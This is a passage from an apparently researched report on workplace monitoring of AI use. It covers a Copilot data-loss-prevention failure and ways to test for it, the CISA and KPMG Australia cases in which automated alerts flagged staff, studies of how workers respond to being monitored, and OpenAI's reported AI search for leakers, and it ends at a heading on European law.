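| Nobody asked Copilot about a confidential email | On | 0 |
| Copilot blocked 20 confidential emails, but the employer had not turned on alerts | On | 0 |
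| Copilot summarised 20 confidential emails because the rule failed | On | 0 |

The second row is realistic. Microsoft's *MC1088731* (2025), which announced a preview of the email rule, said the preview did not support alerts or audit records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) said of an earlier preview, which covered files, that it was "very hard to know" when the rule had blocked anything. Alerts later became available, but administrators must configure them in each policy. Some rules are designed not to block anything, at least at first. For example, Microsoft's default policy for sensitive data in Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode, where it only logs matches.

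An employer with alerts turned on might have noticed that it was getting fewer of them. But the rule apparently still worked in other folders, so alerts would not have stopped altogether, and the employer could easily have attributed a two-week drop to something else.

The missing audit data was just as hard to spot, because an entry that lists no file looks like the entry for a general question that needed no file.

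Other security software would not have helped much because, as VentureBeat points out, Copilot retrieved and summarised the emails on Microsoft's servers. Software on the laptop or a network gateway would have recorded what looked like an ordinary Copilot session.

An employer might have discovered the failed rule by searching the audit log for entries in which Copilot read an item labelled "Confidential" and no policy blocked it. VentureBeat recommends such a search for the weeks from 21 January to mid-February. But if the log also omitted the emails, the search would find nothing, and the employer would wrongly conclude that the rule had worked.

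### Planting a test email

A more direct check is to plant a confidential item and ask Copilot about it. Redmond sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. Because the project is invented, Copilot has no other source for it, so any detail in its answer must come from the planted item.

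Redmond ran the test after the fix arrived. The advisory had listed his organisation as affected, and he had not noticed anything wrong until a reader's comment alerted him.

The test also needs a labelled email in each folder, because a test using only the inbox would probably have passed throughout January. The employer should ask Copilot about each email from every application where staff use it. It should also plant an unlabelled email as a control. If Copilot cannot find that one either, its failure to find the labelled email does not show that the rule works.

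Some apparent failures will be documented exceptions. Microsoft's rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and DLP cannot scan files that staff upload directly into a prompt. If the account manager uploaded the client contract instead of pasting its text, DLP would check only the words she typed.

VentureBeat recommends running the test every month. Microsoft issued its advisory 13 days after the first customer reports, so a monthly test on a random day would have had about a 43% chance of falling in that period. A weekly test would have been certain to. Employers should also repeat the test when Microsoft changes the product. In February 2026, for example, Microsoft announced that the rule would also cover Office files stored outside its cloud, using a new method of reading labels. Customers did not have to change any settings, so they had no obvious prompt to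 check that the rule still worked.

Redmond and VentureBeat also recommend a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. The setting works independently of the label rule, but it would not have prevented this failure, which involved email.

### Comparing the log with known actions

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of whether the log for Microsoft's tool for building AI agents was complete. In August 2025, the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for the log to catch up, then compared it with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain and found that four types of event were missing.

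Microsoft fixed all four by early October. When the researchers repeated the test in November, two of them were missing again. In March 2026, those two still appeared only occasionally or not at all, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem.

One successful test is therefore weak evidence that there is no intermittent fault. If the software records an event only half the time, a single test has a 50% chance of missing the fault, while the chance that five independent tests all miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

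The tester's list of actions is useful because it does not come from Microsoft. Redmond names three sources of Copilot records: the audit log, the mailbox copies and an API. An employer can compare them, and any mismatch would reveal an error. But Microsoft produces all three, so one fault could affect them all.

Some gaps are limits of the product. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* reports an administrator's test in which the log recorded administrative changes to agents built in Copilot Studio, but not to Microsoft's ready-made agents or those from other companies. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced records for those two agents but excluded Claude Code on the web, among other things. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* warns that Anthropic's separate audit log export still has no events from Cowork,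 and that the API's activity feed starts only when an employer turns it on. An employer that knows about a gap can restrict the tool or keep its own record.

### Who runs these tests

Some public auditors test DLP with planted data. Department of the Interior OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (2024) examined whether personal data in the department's cloud systems was at risk. According to SC Media, the inspectors ran more than 100 tests between March 2022 and June 2023, using invented data and known methods of stealing it, while watching the department's logs and incident tracking. The tests got past the department's defences, but they covered cloud storage, not an AI assistant.

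There is much less evidence of routine testing by organisations that use Copilot. Korman came across the audit gap while developing a product, and Datadog sells security monitoring. Customers reported the email fault on 21 January, and some of them may have found it through a test, so VentureBeat goes too far in asserting that the fault lasted four weeks because nobody tested the rule on those folders. Redmond makes the same criticism of Microsoft, which should have been able to check the Sent Items folder easily before release.

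Freestone cites a World Economic Forum report that found about a third of organisations had no process for validating the security of AI before deploying it. Organisations that had one could still have missed the email fault if a later update introduced it.

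## Staff caught by automated alerts at CISA and KPMG Australia

Even when a monitor works, someone has to decide what an alert means and what should happen to the person flagged. In summer 2025, automated systems flagged two senior people. One was Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks against hackers. The other was an unnamed partner at KPMG Australia, part of one of the Big Four accounting firms. The public learned of both cases from the press months later.

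### An exception to the ChatGPT block

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which blocked ChatGPT for most employees in 2025 because it feared that sensitive information could be kept or reused outside federal systems. The department had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which kept staff inputs within federal networks.

TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarises what four department officials told the news site Politico. Gottumukkala arrived at CISA in May 2025 and soon asked for permission to use ChatGPT. After getting it, he uploaded contracting documents to the public version. None was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", which restricts who may see them.

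"Cybersecurity sensors" detected the uploads and issued several automated warnings of a kind meant to prevent leaks, but the documents still reached ChatGPT. None of the published accounts explains what triggered the warnings or says that AI did the detecting. The sensors may have searched for the marking, which simple pattern matching could find, or flagged any file sent to ChatGPT.

The alerts led senior department officials to review whether the uploads had harmed security or broken policy. Gottumukkala went through the material with them, and the department's acting general counsel and chief information officer helped assess any harm. Gottumukkala also discussed the proper handling of such documents with CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher. Under department policy, an exposure like this should lead to an investigation and a decision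 on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. In January 2026, it was still unclear what the review had concluded, if anything.

### July or August?

The officials said the sensors detected the uploads in August, with several alerts in the first week. CISA said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some employees had. Hansen, a reporter at the news site MeriTalk, noted that the dates conflict. CISA's statement alone can't disprove the officials' timeline, because Gottumukkala ran the agency, although IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal After Bypassing Own Agency's Security* treats it as disproof.

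Both accounts could be true if the sensors raised alerts weeks after the uploads, for instance because they scanned stored records in batches. Otherwise, one account is wrong. A log of upload and alert times would show whether the alerts were delayed.

The exception was temporary, so the dates matter. If it ended in mid-July, any August upload was made without permission and while ChatGPT was still unblocked for him. If it was still in force, the uploads could still have been a breach, since permission to use ChatGPT might not have covered every document. CISA said he used it "with DHS controls in place", which could mean anything from a written limit on documents to the sensors themselves.

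### Eight questions and a reassignment

Senator Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on 5 February 2026 and requested answers by 19 February (Grassley, 2026). He asked whether Politico's report was accurate, why Gottumukkala had sought permission, what guidance he had received, and how his use compared with the "short-term and limited" use that CISA described. He requested every uploaded document and an unredacted copy of the review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents, and whether Gottumukkala still used public ChatGPT for government business.

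A complete prompt log would show what he uploaded and when, but not why someone approved the exception or what limits came with it. Those facts need a separate record, made at the time of approval. Without one, an employer may be unable to tell whether an alert about an exempt employee shows a breach.

The Trump administration removed Gottumukkala as acting director on 26 February, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and moved him to the department's headquarters. MeriTalk's *Gottumukkala Moves to New DHS Role, Andersen Named Acting CISA Director* gives his new title as director of strategic implementation and quotes a senior official praising his "remarkable job in a thankless task". The uploads may have contributed to the move, but the department did not present it as a punishment, and his time at CISA had included other controversies, among them a disputed polygraph test. The reassignment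 is therefore poor evidence that the alerts led to a sanction.

### A manual uploaded during a test on AI

KPMG Australia began monitoring its internal tests for AI use in 2024, after widespread cheating on such tests between 2016 and 2020. *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat* (2026), an *Australian Financial Review* article archived in the AI Incident Database, gives the fullest account of what the firm found. The tests follow training courses and are open-book. Staff may download and consult the training materials but may not upload them to an AI tool for help with the test.

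The partner, a registered company auditor, took an AI course in July 2025 that recommended downloading a reference manual. The partner uploaded the manual to an AI tool to answer a test question, and KPMG's "internal tools" detected this in August. After an internal investigation, the firm decided to take more than A$10,000 from the partner's future income, and the partner had to redo the test, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

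By mid-February 2026, KPMG had found 28 cases of AI use in internal tests since July, 27 of them involving staff at or below manager level.

This rule is harder to monitor than a ban on an AI tool, because a monitor that flagged all AI use would mostly flag ordinary work. KPMG Australia's *KPMG AU Impact Plan 2025 Databook* (2025) lists 5,000 active monthly users of KymChat, the firm's own AI assistant. Under the rule as the firm's chief executive described it, the partner could perhaps have uploaded the same manual a day later to get a summary. So the monitor, or an investigator, has to connect the upload with a test.

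KPMG has not disclosed how it makes that connection. Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026) refers to the firm's "internal AI detection tools", which could mean tools that use AI or tools that detect its use. The second is more likely, since the chief executive, Andrew Yates, spoke of "monitoring for AI in internal testing". Ordinary code could compare test times with visits to AI websites. It is also unclear whether the tools recorded the upload itself or only a visit that investigators then looked into.

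### Who had to tell the regulator

The partner self-reported to Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ), a professional body that can discipline its members. CA ANZ was still investigating in February 2026. Under the rules, individuals are expected to report themselves to the professional body. Their firm does not have to tell the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates company auditors, about cheating in tests unless that body makes a disciplinary finding.

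KPMG says it told ASIC voluntarily. ASIC told Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, that KPMG had filed no report about auditors cheating with AI before December 2025, when a column in the *Australian Financial Review* revealed that a few first-year staff had used AI to collude on training. By ASIC's account, the column led it to contact KPMG, which then supplied information, including the new detail that a partner was involved. Both accounts may be literally true, because KPMG had no duty to answer.

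ASIC confirmed the incident with KPMG but said it would take no further action until the professional body started disciplinary proceedings, which normally begin when the person at fault reports themselves. Pocock called the arrangement "a joke". City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training* reports that a US regulator, by contrast, penalised firms directly, fining the Dutch arms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million in June 2025 over exam misconduct.

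A former KPMG executive also alleged that the firm had failed to report AI cheating properly, according to *Australian Financial Review* articles reposted in Media Dragon's *KPMG's alleged dirty deeds at odds with CEO's sermon* (2026). KPMG said at the time that it could not substantiate the executive's various claims. Two months later, KPMG Australia admitted in *Investigation into whistleblower allegations* (2026) that its internal investigation had lacked rigour, although an outside law firm had supported the result. The firm's chief executive and head of audit resigned.

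According to The Star's *KPMG Australia CEO and audit head quit over whistleblower investigation* (2026), the complaints behind that admission were about client documents, so the admission does not confirm the claim about AI cheating. It does show that a second review can endorse a poor first one. This matters to an employee who disputes an alert, because the same kind of internal investigation would decide the case.

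### What KPMG changed

After finding its first cases in 2024, KPMG ran an education campaign across the firm and began adding technology to block access to AI during tests. In February 2026, it said it would check that staff who broke the rules had reported themselves to their professional bodies. It also promised to publish the number of AI cheating cases with its annual results.

KPMG Australia's results announcement of 24 August, *FY26 result streamlines business* (2026), gives no such number. The firm may have published it elsewhere, since its misconduct figures for the previous year were in the databook. That databook has no separate line for AI. In June, KPMG Australia (2026) announced a review of how it punishes misconduct, as part of a wider overhaul of its governance.

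### Catching people or stopping them

CISA already blocked ChatGPT but lifted the block for Gottumukkala. KPMG started by catching staff who misused AI and then added a block.

An alert after the event was more useful to KPMG than to CISA, because KPMG could largely repair the damage. The partner redid the test, and the uploaded manual was training material. Once CISA's documents had reached OpenAI, the agency could assess the harm and ask for deletion, but it could not be sure of getting the information back. Blocking is therefore more useful against leaks than against cheating, even if it sometimes stops permitted work.

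Blocking AI during a test also doesn't stop someone from photographing the question with a personal phone. In late 2025, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, decided to end most remote exams because its safeguards could not keep up with cheating systems. Supervising every test would be expensive for KPMG, which monitors more than 20,000 internal tests a year, but it could supervise a sample or only the most important ones.

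### Exceptions for senior staff

Senior staff often handle the most sensitive documents, so granting one of them an exception can remove a control where a leak would do the most harm. Microsoft's Purview can raise the risk scores of senior staff for a similar reason. At CISA, seniority may instead have brought looser controls. One official told Politico that Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT. If so, the people who approved his request had little choice, because they worked for him. But CISA said other employees also had exceptions, which makes his look less like a personal privilege.

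A narrower exception could have let him use ChatGPT while still blocking any file with the official-use marking. Cloudflare's gateway rules work roughly this way. The exception could also have required approval from someone outside his chain of command and expired automatically on a fixed date. CISA did keep one safeguard, since the sensors evidently still covered him after the block was lifted.

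At KPMG, the partner had no exemption from the test rule, and the monitor flagged the upload. KPMG has not said what happened to the other 27 people, so outsiders cannot compare their penalties with the partner's or tell whether the firm treats partners and junior staff equally.

### Who decided, and who found out

KPMG investigated the partner and set the fine, while CA ANZ could impose its own penalty. At CISA, the person under review, Gottumukkala, ran the agency, so the department had to decide. His subordinates were still involved, including Costello, the chief information officer. In January 2026, Gottumukkala tried to remove Costello from that post, but other political appointees stopped him. TechRepublic does not link this to the ChatGPT uploads, but it illustrates how exposed staff can be when they have to enforce rules against the head of their own organisation. The same problem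 arises when executives control the monitor.

Politico reported on CISA's August alerts about five months after they occurred. KPMG's cases took about as long to reach the press, but the firm then explained the rule, gave the number of cases and confirmed the partner's penalty. CISA released a short statement but no findings from the review.

### What the number 28 leaves out

KPMG monitors about 20,000 tests a year. If staff take them at a steady rate, they took roughly 12,500 between July 2025 and mid-February 2026, and KPMG found AI use in about one in 450. The actual rate of cheating may be very different, since this figure includes only the cases KPMG caught. The table shows three invented situations that would all produce a count of 28.

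| Situation | Real breaches | Caught | Missed | People wrongly found to have cheated | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches nearly everyone | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Most people cheat on their phones | 280 | 28 | 252 | 0 | 28 |
| Investigators confirm some false alarms | 40 | 18 | 22 | 10 | 28 |

To estimate how many breaches its monitoring tools miss, KPMG could ask volunteers to use AI during a test, some on work laptops and some on phones, and count how many the tools flag. Planting a confidential email to test Copilot follows the same idea. The results would show which methods of cheating the tools can detect, but not how often staff use each one.

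To show how often its alerts lead to false accusations, the firm could publish how many alerts its investigators dismissed and ask someone independent to recheck a sample of the cases they confirmed. The number of dismissed alerts matters because most alerts can be false when breaches are rare. The firm's databook gives some of this information for serious misconduct in general. A conduct panel reviewed 37 matters in the year to June 2025 and substantiated 32. No comparable figure is public for AI use in tests. The partner's case is not particularly in doubt, since the partner reported it to CA ANZ.

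The CISA case is even less informative about error rates. Other employees also had exceptions, and the public does not know whether any of them uploaded marked documents without triggering an alert, or triggered one with a harmless file.

Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. If KPMG reports more cases next year, staff may be cheating more, or the improved tools may be catching more of them. A drop could mean that the block worked or that staff switched to their phones. Yates said that KPMG found AI use "as soon as" it began monitoring in 2024, which suggests that some staff were using AI in tests before then.

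## How workers respond to being monitored by AI

Suppose the account manager's firm announces that it will log every prompt and flag any that contain client data. A month later, the number of flagged prompts has halved. At least four responses by staff could explain the drop.

### Four responses behind one number

| Response | What the account manager does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
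| Obeying the rule | Stops pasting contracts but still uses AI for permitted work | Breaches fall on all the tools she uses, including her own |
| Giving up permitted use | Stops using AI even for tasks that the policy allows | Permitted use falls and does not reappear on other tools |
| Moving to unapproved tools | Pastes the contracts into a chatbot on her phone | Records from outside the firm's systems, such as chat histories that staff volunteer |
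| Hiding use | Replaces the client's name before pasting, or passes off an AI summary as her own | A comparison of what she discloses with a full record of what she did |

To show that monitoring caused any of these responses, researchers would need a comparison group. A firm with 40 teams could monitor a random 20 first and compare them with the rest. But someone would also have to record what the other 20 teams did, which is itself a kind of monitoring. Outside researchers could keep those records where the firm cannot read them.

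No public experiment appears to have tested prompt logging in this way. *When Less Is More* (2026) comes closest. It studied a firm whose AI platform stored the full text and time of every query staff sent. The researchers linked the queries to personnel and sales records from March to December 2025, and used a language model to classify each query as work-related, generic or personal.

This firm wanted its staff to use AI more, so it set them a monthly usage target. Staff repeated queries most often near the monthly deadline, and did so less when the firm lowered the target. Some were evidently repeating queries to reach the target. People sometimes repeat a query to get a better answer, but that would not explain the timing, since the tool had not changed.

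Staff who know what a log counts can change the count without changing much else, and they can probably do the same with the number of flagged prompts. The study can't show how people would have used AI without a log, because the firm logged everyone.

### An AI monitor or a human one

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments to test whether people react differently when an AI monitors them than when a person does. In the first, 107 people each recalled one time an AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time a person had.

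The second and third experiments took place on video calls. Groups of students listed themes for a theme park, believing that either an AI or a research assistant was monitoring their work. The "AI" was only a Zoom account that the researchers had created. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone thinking up attractions. In the second experiment, the assistant joined the call and spoke, but the AI sent a written message, so the third experiment used written messages for both.

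In the fourth study, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. An AI or a person would analyse some of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their development.

The table gives one result from each experiment. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

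| Experiment | Measure | AI monitor | Human monitor | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: recalled events, 107 people | Wish to resist, from 1 to 7 | 3.54 | 2.93 | 0.31 |
| 2: video call, 157 people | Ideas produced alone | 6.07 | 8.37 | −0.52 |
| 3: video call, 117 people | Ideas produced alone | 6.18 | 7.74 | −0.43 |
| 4: imagined job, calls used for evaluation | Intention to quit, from 1 to 7 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 0.18 (not significant) |
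| 4: imagined job, calls used for development | Intention to quit, from 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 4.55 | −0.13 (not significant) |

Students also complained more when the monitor was an AI. In the second experiment, 31% of those monitored by AI criticised the monitoring in their feedback, compared with 7% of those monitored by a human. In the third, the figures were 12% and 0%.

Schlund and Zitek argue that people resist an AI monitor because it makes them feel less free. Participants reported less autonomy when the AI monitored them, which seemed to explain their complaints but did not explain why they produced fewer ideas. None of the experiments included a group without monitoring, so they cannot show whether an AI monitor is worse than no monitor.

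By contrast, five earlier experiments in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found that people accepted tracking more readily when only technology did it, because they worried less about being judged. These results may be compatible with Schlund and Zitek's, since the AI's disadvantage disappeared when their participants expected feedback for their own development. People may prefer an AI monitor when nobody will judge them, but a human one when the judgment has consequences.

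On that reading, a warning that only the employee sees should provoke less resistance than a risk score that an analyst reads. Most of the monitors in this report can lead to human review and sometimes to discipline, so they are closer to the evaluation condition.

People also tend to believe that algorithms ignore context. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) argues that this loss of context shapes whether workers comply with algorithmic surveillance, change their behaviour or resist. The study surveyed 435 European online workers three times, which can reveal patterns but is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. Algorithms do sometimes miss context. For example, Purview had no record of why the departing account manager was summarising 14 contracts.

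### Does monitoring reduce rule-breaking?

Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and his colleagues found that monitoring can backfire, even though people who expect to be caught have a reason to behave. Mellor (2022) describes two of their studies in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*. In an experiment with 200 US employees, those told they would work under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat on a series of tasks than those who were not. In a second study, of 100 employees, the monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and deliberately work slowly. Mellor does not give the cheating rates, so the size of the effect on cheating is unclear from her report.

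The experiment is better evidence of cause than the second study, because employers with more theft have more reason to monitor. In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Thiel explains that people under frequent monitoring feel less in control of their choices and therefore less responsible for them. Similarly, an employee whose AI use is monitored might assume that any prompt the monitor lets through is allowed, and stop thinking about what she pastes.

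Two meta-analyses combine the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. These figures come from a working paper that preceded the published article. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. The table shows correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive figure means that monitored workers scored higher.

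| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Feeling that privacy is invaded | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | – |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Counterproductive behaviour means deliberately breaking workplace norms, such as by wasting the employer's resources. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation between workers. The estimate comes from 11 samples, only one of them from a laboratory, and relies on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues. As in Thiel's second study, some employers may have been monitoring because staff misbehaved. Siegel and colleagues also cite individual studies in which monitoring was associated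 with less misconduct. The average correlation is therefore weak evidence that monitoring makes people behave worse, but it doesn't support the idea that monitoring usually makes them behave better.

Monitoring may work better when it targets a specific habit. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a target to meet. Staff can easily tell whether they are following a similarly specific rule, such as "use only your company account", but not a vague one like "use good judgement with client data". Siegel and colleagues also cite a 2002 study in which employees concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the rest. A firm that monitors only what staff paste into AI tools might therefore find that they check the output less carefully.

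At KPMG Australia, 28 people used AI in internal tests after the firm had begun monitoring and run an education campaign, so these measures deterred only some staff, if any. Monitoring that doesn't deter serious breaches can still be worthwhile if it detects them.

The increase in stress probably carries over best to AI monitoring, because both meta-analyses found it, but its size is harder to predict. Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centres or laboratories, where employers or researchers typically measured speed and output. Workers' prompts can reveal much more than these measures do. Ravid and colleagues class the monitoring of private thoughts and feelings as the most invasive kind, although what was monitored made no clear difference to stress in their data.

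### Giving up permitted use

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) provides the best evidence of a chilling effect on AI use. In its experiment, workers received recommendations from an AI and could switch their answers to match. They relied on the AI less when an evaluator could see how much they used it, and their performance fell. The researcher found no improvement in accuracy after accounting for whether workers had switched, so they had not simply become better at choosing when to follow the AI.

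The workers feared being penalised, and they did penalise others when they were the evaluators. On average, they penalised someone slightly more for adopting three more AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

The AI was there to help with the task, so these workers gave up useful help that nobody had forbidden. A prompt log can also make AI use visible, but its effect depends on who sees it. If the account manager's boss gets a monthly report on how often she uses Copilot, she is in much the same position as the workers in the experiment. The effect may be weaker if only a security analyst can open the log, and only after an alert.

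*Chat First, Worry Later*, the survey of 224 people who use ChatGPT at work, found that those with greater privacy concerns used ChatGPT less often and for fewer kinds of task, especially where the employer had no AI policy. Clear rules might therefore give cautious staff the confidence to use AI where it is allowed. But the survey measured concern about privacy in general, which people can have even if no one monitors them, and it could not show that this concern caused the lower use.

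If monitoring leads staff to use AI less, some of that reduction may be harmless. A lawyer who keeps a document out of a chatbot because they are unsure whether it is privileged may be making the right decision. To measure the harm, a firm would need to know which tasks people had stopped using AI for, and whether they then did those tasks more slowly or less well.

### Moving to other tools and hiding use

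Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. Free public tools were used for work by 70% of employees, and tools from their employer by 42%.

Employees can hide their AI use without breaking a rule. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 17% of employees had hidden AI use without admitting to any breach. They may have feared looking lazy or replaceable. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

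These surveys cannot show that monitoring caused staff to hide their AI use. Employers might have started monitoring because they already suspected concealment, or both could have a common cause, such as strict managers. Surveying the same employees before and after their firm introduced monitoring would give better evidence, particularly if their answers could be compared with those of teams not yet monitored.

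Surveys also rely on people to admit what they do. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) tried to avoid this problem with 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Some workers answered a direct question about using AI. Others took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Typically, one group sees a list of harmless statements and says only how many are true of them. A second group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the averages were 2.00 and 2.14, about 14% of people would have done the sensitive thing.

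The list experiment gave an estimate of about 14%, which did not differ significantly from the direct question's, so there was no clear sign that anonymity made people more honest. But among 408 workers who donated their ChatGPT histories, 68% had used ChatGPT for help with a submission at least once, though only 13.5% had done so for 2% or more of their submissions.

The 408 donors were not a random sample, so the gap between 14% and 68% does not measure how many people lied. The histories do show that a figure such as 44% is hard to interpret, because it may combine people who broke a rule once with people who break it every day. They also record 60 submissions in which workers used AI although the instructions prohibited it. The researchers who had commissioned the work had no effective checks, and they approved and paid for all 60.

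There is less evidence that monitoring pushes people towards other tools. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real task online and told them whether an AI or a person would judge their work. Those with an AI judge produced more, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, though this did not appear to explain the differences in quantity or quality. The AI judged the finished work and did not check which tools people used, so the result only hints at how staff would respond to having their AI use monitored.

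A closer parallel is employers' earlier monitoring of office computers to stop staff from browsing the web for fun. According to Siegel and colleagues, this monitoring became less important once people could browse on their own smartphones. Staff can now use chatbots on their phones too.

People also hide AI use while staying on approved tools. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, the interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, one participant described their AI use to their employer only in general terms because they feared that details would lead to restrictions. Some participants avoided leaving AI-generated material that could get them into trouble. They were responding to bans and possible restrictions rather than to monitoring, and they had more to lose than most workers because AI helped them keep pace with their colleagues. Still, an employer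 that punishes staff for being open about their AI use can expect to learn less about it.

### What might reduce the harm

Workers' reactions seem to depend on the stated purpose of monitoring. In Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment, people reported more autonomy and less intention to quit when they expected feedback for their own development. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring for performance appraisal, loss prevention or profit was associated with worse attitudes (a correlation of −0.20), while monitoring for administration or safety was not (0.05, from only three samples). Monitoring with no stated purpose was not associated with better performance.

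An employer that monitors AI use can use prompt logs to catch and punish people who leak data, or to warn them before they do it. Staff will judge the purpose of the monitoring by what the employer does after the first alerts. If a firm describes its monitor as a learning aid and then uses it to discipline someone, it will struggle to convince staff of that purpose again.

Feedback does not necessarily make monitoring feel helpful. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, monitoring with feedback was associated with more stress (0.27) than monitoring without it (−0.02). But all the stress studies without feedback took place in laboratories, while three of the four with feedback did not, so the difference may come more from studying people in real jobs than from feedback.

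Telling staff about monitoring has mixed effects. Mellor mentions a study in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%. But employees who accept monitoring may still break the rules, and in Thiel's experiment, the people told about the surveillance cheated more. Monitoring can deter staff from breaking the rules, or from using AI in permitted ways, only if they know or suspect it exists.

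A more precise notice could help with the second problem. If the account manager knows that the firm flags bank details and client names, and that nobody reads her other prompts, she has less reason to avoid asking Copilot for help with a difficult email. The firm would have to do what the notice says. Workers should also find narrower monitoring easier to accept. Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, but higher stress across the types of monitoring they could compare.

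Thiel and his colleagues advise employers to give staff a say in when monitoring is appropriate. European employers may have to consult staff anyway. The evidence for this advice is indirect. In BRINK News, Thiel says that monitored employees were less likely to feel a loss of control and misbehave if they felt their company treated them fairly. That suggests fairness matters, but it doesn't show whether consulting staff makes them feel fairly treated. An employer with a record of treating staff unfairly may get little benefit from one meeting about its new monitor.

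### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

Staff may also worry that an employer will use its records for purposes other than enforcing AI rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report by the news site The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security staff reportedly give the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

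It is not known whether OpenAI has identified anyone this way, how this version of ChatGPT differs from others, or how often it suggests the wrong people. The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had described an internal data analysis agent with access to Slack and company documents, which could be used for this, but nobody has confirmed that it is.

OpenAI's staff privacy policy gives it broad scope for such a search. The US and Canada version (OpenAI, 2023) covers emails to and from work addresses, use of company systems, activity on company devices and internet logs. OpenAI may use this information to investigate breaches of company policy and prevent the loss of company data. The policy does not mention searching messages with AI, but it states that OpenAI does not use personal information for automated decision-making. A tool that only suggests names could be consistent with that statement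 if investigators do more than accept its suggestions. OpenAI may have changed the policy since 2023.

Having access to a leaked document is weak evidence of having leaked it. Suppose an article quotes a safety memo that 60 employees could open. If one of them leaked it, under 2% of the people with access are guilty. If the leaker photographed a colleague's screen, all 60 may be innocent. Investigators might narrow the list to five people who had discussed the memo on Slack, but those five may be the people who worked on it most, or who had openly objected to it.

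Using AI to search for the source of a news article creates a particular problem for whistleblowers, because the search works the same way whether the article revealed a product launch or a concealed safety failure. Someone who first raised the failure internally, as employers usually want, would leave messages that made them an obvious suspect if the story later reached the press. Colleagues who understood this might avoid opening a memo about the failure or discussing it in writing, and managers would then hear about fewer problems.

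The tool could deter employees from speaking up even if it worked poorly, because they cannot know how well it works. There is no evidence that it has deterred anyone at OpenAI. The company has legitimate reasons to look for leaks, which can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

An employer could limit the risk by requiring someone outside the security team to approve each search, and by forbidding searches for people who contacted a regulator or used an internal reporting channel. OpenAI's 2023 privacy policy contains no such exception, although a separate policy might contain one. The employer could also track how many concerns staff raise internally. If leaks and internal reports both fell after it introduced such a tool, it should consider whether people had become afraid to report problems at all.

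## What European law allows an employer to monitor

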